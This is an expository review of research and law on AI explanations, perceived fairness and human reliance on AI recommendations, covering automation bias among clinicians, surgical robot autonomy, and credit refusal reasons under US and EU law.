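In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested how explanations affect perceived fairness and decisions. They asked 600 people whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid 5 pence for each right answer. Everyone received the same AI recommendations. Six were wrong, all in line with stereotypes. The AI labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

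One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw job-related words such as "research" highlighted, and a third also saw gendered words highlighted, such as pronouns or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same recommendations on these biographies.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when its explanations highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered ones, although its errors were identical. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. According to Gallaga's University of Texas article on the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, gendered highlights made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than job-related ones did.

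Overriding the AI more often did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with explanations based on job-related words and 58.0% with explanations based on gendered words. These differences could be due to chance. People who distrusted the AI's explanations rejected its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Explanations that highlighted gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while those that highlighted job-related words widened it. People who saw gendered words highlighted tended to correct for the stereotype whether or not the AI was right, so they made fewer errors about women and more about men, without catching more of the AI's mistakes overall. This narrowed the gap because the researchers had chosen an AI whose errors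 followed stereotypes. With an AI that had no such bias, the same behaviour could have created a gap.

A company that wanted its system to seem fair could therefore choose a model that relies on harmless-looking words, even if it made exactly the same mistakes as one that didn't. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite studies in which people became more willing to accept sensitive inputs after learning that these made a model more accurate or evened out its errors. Perceived fairness is worth measuring because people may refuse to use a system they consider unfair, but measuring it is a poor substitute for checking outcomes.

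A more direct approach is to tell decision-makers about bias between groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with a simulated AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. The difference averaged 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI's recommendations, and 11 with the chart as well.

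The number of decisions could explain this whole improvement. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger differences between groups when there are fewer cases. Participants were right about 60% of the time, and an unbiased person with that accuracy would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the number of decisions made no significant difference, but these figures suggest it matters a great deal. Their experiment is therefore not good evidence that the charts made people fairer.

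### Auditing decisions by group

An audit by group compares a system's decisions about many real people in different groups. It can detect the effect of a proxy even if nobody knows which input is responsible. It can also expose both kinds of misleading explanation, because it tests the decisions themselves. But an auditor needs to know who belongs to each group, which is why the EU made its exception for sensitive data.

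A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate selection rates but has to estimate the false positive rate. Rates for small groups are also very uncertain. If a bank approves 30 of 50 applicants from a minority, the margin of error on its 60% approval rate is about 14 percentage points. An audit can also miss bias entirely if it uses the wrong outcome, as an audit of the hospital program's cost predictions would have.

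Auditors also have to choose a definition of fairness, and a system that passes on one measure often fails on another. In the lending example, the model would pass an audit that looked only at predictive value but fail one that looked at false positive rates. The choice depends on who suffers from each mistake, so an audit report should give several measures instead of a single verdict.

Explanations can help developers trace the source of a gap between groups that an audit has found. Daish and colleagues propose shuffling one input among applicants, running the model again and measuring how much the gap shrinks. If shuffling applicants' universities reduced a 15-point gap to 5 points, that input would account for 10 points. Developers could then investigate whether university was a proxy for gender. This method explains the group pattern, which a separate bar chart for each applicant would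 not do.

Group statistics can't replace explanations of individual decisions. If the lender in the earlier example reduced the false positive rate to 5% in both groups, it would still refuse 25 reliable applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and each would need to know why they were refused in order to contest the decision.

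## Clinical decision aids and surgical robots

Hospitals usually have a doctor review an AI's suggestions before acting on them, assuming the doctor will catch its mistakes. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that people do not always review an AI's output effectively or consistently. Researchers who know which suggestions are wrong, often because they planted the errors themselves, can measure how well doctors catch them.

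### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
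|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high on the scale, which can send a healthy woman for further tests. The screen offered a heat map of each mammogram, but this visual explanation was evidently not enough to protect them.

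The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice. Ten right answers in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and few hospitals would knowingly use a program that is wrong 30% of the time. Every radiologist also saw suggestions throughout, so the study cannot show how they would have done on the same 12 mammograms without help.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. With the AI, the count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to show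 that experience fully protects against automation bias, especially since the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

A comparison without AI also shows how many errors the doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice while a program listened and suggested diagnoses. The program ran in all 260 consultations, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

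When the program was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the agreement would have happened without the program. The program's suggestions were based only on what was said in the conversation, so a doctor who asked the wrong questions could have led both the doctor and the program to the same wrong diagnosis.

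Overall, the suggestions helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the program and 62.3% without it. However, one of the three authors works for the company that makes the program. The doctors without it were also not allowed to look anything up, which would have made the program seem more useful than it would be in an ordinary doctor's office.

### How far a doctor should defer to a language model

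*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

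Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both scores are averages over six cases, and the second group saw errors in only three of them. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies an average loss of about 23 points in the cases with errors.

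Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information misleads doctors whatever its source. They argue that how much a doctor should defer to an AI depends on how accurate it is compared with the doctor. *Do as AI say* supports the first point, since doctors in that study often failed to reject wrong advice even when they thought it came from a colleague. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group that received flawed advice from a person, so it cannot show that doctors are more easily misled by a machine than by a person. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

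There is also some evidence that doctors can defer too little to AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A later trial by Everett and colleagues found a gain, however, so the way doctors use a model seems to matter.

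In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but agreement was a poor guide to whether the AI had improved their decisions. When clinicians reading MRI scans first gave a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they kept their own answer far more often than they changed it.

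According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where an AI consistently outperforms doctors, it also does better alone than with a doctor. This may be true of some tasks, but hospitals would first have to establish that the AI is better for their own patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that scored only 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who deferred to this model because AI tends to do well in studies would have misjudged how its accuracy compared with their own.

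A program that is wrong about chest pain can also repeat the mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague with the same mistaken belief misleads only the few people who ask for advice. This is a reason to have some doctors who can catch the program's errors, even if it is more accurate than they are on average.

### Screening trials with real patients

Trials on real patients are more reassuring than experiments with planted errors, at least for screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screening rounds in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), which suggests that the AI did not lead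 radiologists to overlook other cancers. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, marking images with AI in real time raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors may have followed some wrong marks, but the additional findings outweighed any they missed as a result. Marks on an image are also easier to check than a diagnosis based on a long medical history.

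Routine use of AI may weaken the skill doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could explain some of the fall.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the AI easier to interpret and doctors more accurate. In 22, some kinds of explanation increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. The two groups overlap because a single study could find that one format helped and another was harmful. The number of favourable studies is little guide to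 the size of any benefit.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the bias of a deliberately biased model. Clinicians judged why hospital patients had acute respiratory failure, with help from a model that read chest X-rays. One biased version favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. These heat maps could have alerted an attentive clinician to the bias, but they did not reliably protect clinicians from it. To recognise the problem, clinicians had to know what a sensible heat map looks like and consider why this one looked odd.

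Written reasons might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis.

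| Form of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed right diagnoses | How often they followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

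The ranges reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was right or wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which led radiologists to follow wrong diagnoses most of the time. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. If the radiologists who saw reasoning had been checking it, they should have followed correct diagnoses less often when the reasoning was faulty. Instead, they followed them 94.0% of the time when it was faulty and 90.8% when it was sound.

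Part of the gain came simply from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases in which all three forms of answer were equally right or wrong. Radiologists were then 94.0% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect. However, this analysis leaves out the cases in which the form of answer could matter most, and another that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured reasoning. The experiment is fairly good evidence that step-by-step answers lead to better diagnoses, but poor evidence that they do so by exposing errors.

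GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so most of them would have done better by following it more often. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes on such cases. But the remaining mistakes might be harder to notice, and radiologists who rarely saw one would have less reason to check.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

A surgeon cannot put back bone that a robot has removed, whereas a radiologist who doubts a decision aid's suggestion can look at the scan again. How closely the surgeon has to watch the robot depends partly on how much it does by itself. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's level of autonomy using a widely used scale from 0 to 5.

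| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Purely remote-controlled instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | Steadies or restricts movements while the surgeon stays in control | Robots that keep a tool out of a forbidden area |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has defined | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
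| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation under a surgeon's supervision | None in clinical use |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | None in clinical use |

Most of the robots Lee and colleagues examined were at level 1. Besides TSolution One, the only ones at level 3 were iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which helps take prostate biopsies, and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair for transplants. A surgeon who hears that a robot is "autonomous" should therefore ask which task it performs alone and who made the plan.

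Bone largely keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, so a plan made from a scan stays valid. Soft tissue stretches and shifts, and the plan may be out of date after the first cut. Many researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Shahid and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2026 and included 220. They found no case of a robot trained this way operating autonomously on a living person.

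Success in a simulator also does not reliably predict success on a real robot. Only seven of the studies compared the two directly. In one, the real robot's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than in simulation, while in another it was 50 points lower. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal proofs of safe behaviour or tests designed to meet regulators' requirements. The windpipe robot developed by Smith and colleagues is at a similarly early stage.

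### What a surgeon has to see before taking over

A surgeon who supervises a robot first needs to know whether it has correctly located the patient. Registration aligns the robot's map, usually based on a scan, with the body on the operating table. If the map is two millimetres off, the robot will put a screw two millimetres from where it should go, even if the plan is perfect. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration.

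Surgeons can't reliably see when an X-ray image is misaligned with a three-dimensional scan. In an experiment on spine surgery, Cho and colleagues showed people different visualisations of this alignment, called registration. People could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify an alignment. Other researchers developed an automatic check, but it failed in more than 6% of cases. Surgeons therefore need an estimate of how uncertain the registration is, preferably one that shows where on the body it is least certain.

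The surgeon also needs to see where the robot is about to move. Software can simulate the movement on a virtual copy of the patient, or a headset can draw the planned path over the body. The surgeon can then spot a mistake and object before the robot moves, rather than noticing it only as it happens.

A robot can also report how confident it is and hand over control when its confidence is low. Researchers built such a system for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, an experimental robot for soft-tissue surgery. The system reduced the operator's working time compared with fully manual control. As with diagnostic software, handing over control this way protects the patient only if the robot's confidence falls when it is likely to fail.

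Finally, the surgeon needs a way to stop or correct the robot quickly without disrupting the operation. Shared control can make this easier because the surgeon takes part throughout. In an experiment on drilling holes for spinal screws, one system combined a visual overlay, forces the surgeon could feel and a model of where the surgeon was looking. It did better than either the surgeon or the robot alone.

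Explaining why an AI chose a particular path matters more during planning, when the surgeon has time to consider alternatives. Cho and colleagues found that explanation methods for surgical AI were mostly still concepts. In most current systems, surgeons have to translate an AI's suggestion into robot commands themselves, which gives them a chance to question it. If engineers automated that step to save time, they would need to replace the check it provides.

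### What patients believe and what they want to know

Patients under anaesthetic cannot supervise the robot, so they make their decision when they consent to the operation. Many do so with only a vague idea of what the robot does. Spine robots mainly help surgeons plan the operation and line up their instruments. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) surveyed 116 patients at a Los Angeles hospital, most of them at a first consultation, and found that 69% thought a robot could perform most or all of the surgery, including 17% who thought it could perform all of it.

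Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that the survey question was ambiguous. A robot that guides the drill might seem to "perform" much of an operation even if the surgeon makes every decision. The question was also about what a robot can do, which some patients may have taken to mean what is technically possible. The survey is stronger evidence that patients and surgeons use the same words differently than that two-thirds of patients expect the robot to operate by itself.

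Three of the 15 patients who had already had robot-assisted spine surgery were unsure whether a robot had been involved. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery in Tennessee, eight of whom did not know whether a robot had taken part.

Patients seem to care less about the robot than hospital advertising might suggest. In the spine survey, 65% expected robotic surgery to be more accurate, but 73% had no preference between otherwise identical operations with and without a robot. Only six of the 94 who answered yes or no had looked for a surgeon who used one. The expectation of greater accuracy has some support, since reviews that combined many studies found that robots helped surgeons place spinal screws more accurately. But in an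 early randomised trial, 93% of screws placed by hand were in acceptable positions, compared with 85% of those placed with a robot. Better placement also doesn't guarantee less pain or a faster recovery.

Wu and colleagues asked patients about semi-autonomous robots, which can carry out some actions without the surgeon's direct control. Fifty-six per cent were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with such a robot, but only 14% were as willing if the robot would control decisions that could leave them disabled. All the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room. The interviewers began by describing several benefits of these robots, which may have made the patients more favourable.

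The patients also chose from a list what they would need to know before consenting:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The surgical team's experience with robots | 86% |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a failure | 74% |
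| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments between the manufacturer and the surgeon or hospital | 22% |

Most of this concerns performance and responsibility, and a surgeon could explain it without describing any algorithm. Some patients also worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation by hand. The fall in unassisted adenoma detection after routine AI use suggests this worry is reasonable. A surgeon could address this concern by telling patients how often they still perform the operation without the robot.

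Watkins and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain what the robot does and doesn't do, who stays in control and what the alternatives are, then ask the patient to describe those roles in their own words. This takes longer than handing over a leaflet, but it reveals misunderstandings while the patient can still change their mind. Watkins and colleagues also advise hospitals to avoid pictures and slogans that suggest the robot operates independently.

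### What US rules require users to be told

In the United States, FDA rules on prescription devices mainly require manufacturers to inform doctors. The labelling must give licensed practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, such as its intended uses, hazards, contraindications and precautions. These general rules do not require explanations of a device's individual outputs, and they do not give patients a right to be told that it uses AI. Patients therefore depend largely on their surgeon for the information in the table above.

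The FDA has also published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. Strong and colleagues highlight its attention to how well the human and the AI perform together, which a manufacturer cannot learn by testing the AI alone. The principles are recommendations, so a manufacturer can obtain clearance without following them all. Most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues examined came without clinical testing data, so a surgeon may have little evidence for judging them.

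Explanation has a more direct legal role for software that only advises. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that make recommendations to health professionals do not count as medical devices. To be exempt, a program must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images cannot be exempt, so a program that reads mammograms is a device even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

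A company that sells treatment advice based on patients' records can avoid FDA device regulation partly by showing the reasons for its advice. The exemption makes sense if doctors use those reasons to catch mistakes. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment could read all of GPT-4's reasoning but still followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses.

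## Credit decisions and automated financial advice

Someone who is refused a loan cannot override the bank's model and wants reasons or a remedy. Loan officers and investors can reject a program's advice, so they mainly need to know when the advice is likely to be bad.

### From a score to a refusal letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

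The reasons a lender gives must be factors that the model actually scored, even if a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, has no clear connection with repayment. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a letter to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

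Suppose a lender's model adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 600. One applicant gets 585.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Quickest way to gain 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 90 | 150 | 95 | Wait three years |
| Late payments | 110 | 160 | 150 | Wait 18 months |
| Share of card limit in use | 165 | 185 | 185 | Pay off $400 |
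| Income | 220 | 210 | 170 | Earn $9,000 more a year |
| Total | 585 | 705 | 600 | |

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who barely passed. If the lender lists the two largest shortfalls, the first method produces "length of credit history" and "late payments", while the second produces "late payments" and "share of card limit in use".

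The applicant could have passed by paying off $400 on the card, but only the second letter mentions the card, and it does not have to give the amount. Both methods measure how much the applicant differs from other people, without accounting for how easily the applicant could change.

If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its own reasons, so one refusal can come with two sets of reasons that don't match.

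### What changed in US law in 2025 and 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that use complex models not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if it was not the real reason. For example, a lender that refused someone because of their profession probably could not write "insufficient projected income". A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

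The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and a 2022 circular on complex algorithms among the many documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The duty survived because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and the commentary in force in August 2026 still required lenders to describe accurately the factors they had scored. However, lenders have lost the agency's examples of how the duty applies to unusual data, where they most needed them.

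A larger change concerns disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), under Regulation B a lender could for decades break the law without intending to discriminate, if a practice had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. The agency now holds that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

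The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, so lenders currently work under the new version. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

Refusal letters can't replace the test that was lost with the old rule. A bank that penalises career breaks, and so refuses many reliable women, could accurately give "gap in employment" as the reason in every letter. Under the old rule, a regulator could have compared the bank's refusals of men and women and made it justify penalising career breaks.

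Other laws still allow such claims in some cases. The US Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it gave inaccurate reasons in refusal letters.

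### What the phone customer was entitled to know

The credit assessment firm gave the Austrian phone customer a limited explanation. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, although the phone operator had refused her for lack of creditworthiness.

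The Court held that if there was such a difference, the company had to explain how it had reached the real result. An explanation therefore has to be faithful as well as clear. Its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. The company cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a technical disclosure that included the formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that the customer could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that a formula alone, or a description of every step, would not be sufficient, but that an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

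The expert's version would have been hard to read, but it could have been checked. With the Court's more readable version, the customer has to trust the company unless someone with access to the model checks it. The procedure for trade secrets can provide such a check, because a data-protection authority or a court receives the disputed material. The Court did not allow Austrian law to exclude access as a rule where it would expose a trade secret.

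The procedure can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

The US and EU rules differ in what they give a refused borrower:

| | US Regulation B | EU data-protection law after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals by a person or a model | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing |
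| How the person gets the explanation | With the refusal, or on request | On request |
| Content | The principal reasons | Which personal data the company used, and how |
| Need it explain how a factor counted? | No | Yes, in understandable terms |

A decision can fall outside the EU rule if a person genuinely reviews it, but a nominal review may not be enough. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

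Authorities have begun to enforce these rulings. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application but rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian authority barred the agency from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. The same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for sending boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications it had rejected automatically.

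These rights do not depend on Article 86 of the AI Act, but they could still change because the EU's Digital Omnibus package also reopens data-protection law. In *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the Commission presents the package as simplification when in substance it changes basic safeguards.

### Reasons a borrower can act on

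The withdrawn CFPB circular describes refusal letters as a way to prevent discrimination, correct lenders' mistakes and help people improve their credit. The letters are probably best at correcting mistakes. An applicant who has never paid late knows immediately that something is wrong when the letter cites "late payments", but one who has paid late learns very little about how to get a loan.

An applicant who is refused a loan needs recourse, meaning a change that is possible, affordable and likely to get the loan approved. Counterfactuals are designed for this, but the program that searches for them needs data on how difficult each change would be for the applicant. Paying off $400 is easy for one applicant and impossible for another. Some changes also affect several inputs at once. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job gains income but may lose points for having a new employer.

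Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) pointed out that lenders usually lack this information about applicants' lives. They could ask, but a refused applicant might not want to tell the bank more about their health or family in return for better advice.

Germany's new credit score is a real test of how much a readable score helps. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a model that used about 250 pieces of data with a points system based on 12 published criteria. People can view their data for free and recalculate their own score, as Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. This system is close to what Rudin recommends for credit. SCHUFA reports that the score still predicts well, but the evidence comes from testing by SCHUFA and its customers.

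For having no record of payment problems, a person receives 264 of the maximum 999 points. Someone who has just settled an unpaid debt receives 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. A person with an unpaid debt gets no score, so settling it helps immediately. But two years later, that person is still 112 points behind someone who never had the problem, and can only wait. Five of the 12 criteria, including the person's own age, measure how old something is or how long ago it happened, which makes them easy to understand but almost impossible to change quickly.

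Advice also becomes outdated when the model changes. Under SCHUFA's new model, 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, so 8% would be over five million. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating dropped although their finances had not changed. One person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints are not a representative sample, but they show that publishing a new formula does not explain why it replaced the old one.

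A published score is also of limited use if the lender uses a different one. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of its industry-score customers were using the new score, and that only eight of its 100 largest score customers had switched. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Someone who improves their published score could still be turned down because of an older one.

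Lenders can make their advice last longer by recommending more than the current model requires. In the points example, the bank could tell the applicant to aim for 620 instead of 600. This protects against small updates to the model, but the applicant has to earn the extra points. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for six months, so that it, rather than the applicant, would bear the burden of any update it chose to make in that time.

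### The Apple Card dispute

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said that customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's, and many people concluded that the card discriminated against women.

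The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In its 2021 report, it found no unlawful discrimination against women, either intentional or through disparate impact. It did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had damaged consumers' trust.

Many who complained had assumed that spouses with shared finances would receive similar terms, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. Someone who uses a spouse's card as an authorised user, for example, may have a much thinner record than the spouse who holds the account. The bank could have told customers this without revealing its model.

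The duty to give reasons for refusing credit did little to help Heinemeier Hansson's wife, because she had been approved and her low limit was not a refusal. Under Regulation B, a lender generally does not have to give reasons to someone who accepts the credit it offers, even if the limit is much lower than they had hoped.

An explanation might have prevented much of the anger. But only a comparison of many applicants could show whether the accusation of discrimination was true, and the public had to wait more than a year for that comparison.

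### Loan officers and the pull of a confidence score

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group decided without AI help. The others saw a model's recommendation, its confidence and its 83% accuracy in testing. Most of these groups also saw an explanation in the form of similar past cases, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

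People followed the model more when its confidence was high, and they found those decisions less demanding. SHAP charts did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but improved accuracy overall, and they made people rely more on the model when it was right. This result is more favourable to counterfactuals than Haag's meta-analysis was, so it needs to be replicated.

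The confidence scores were a bad guide to the model's accuracy in this experiment. The model was right on only two of the four applications where its confidence was high, but on three of the four where it was low. Cau and Spano had deliberately included more mistakes than the model would normally make, so the results reveal little about how reliable its scores usually are. But they do show that people will rely on a confidence score without evidence that it is accurate.

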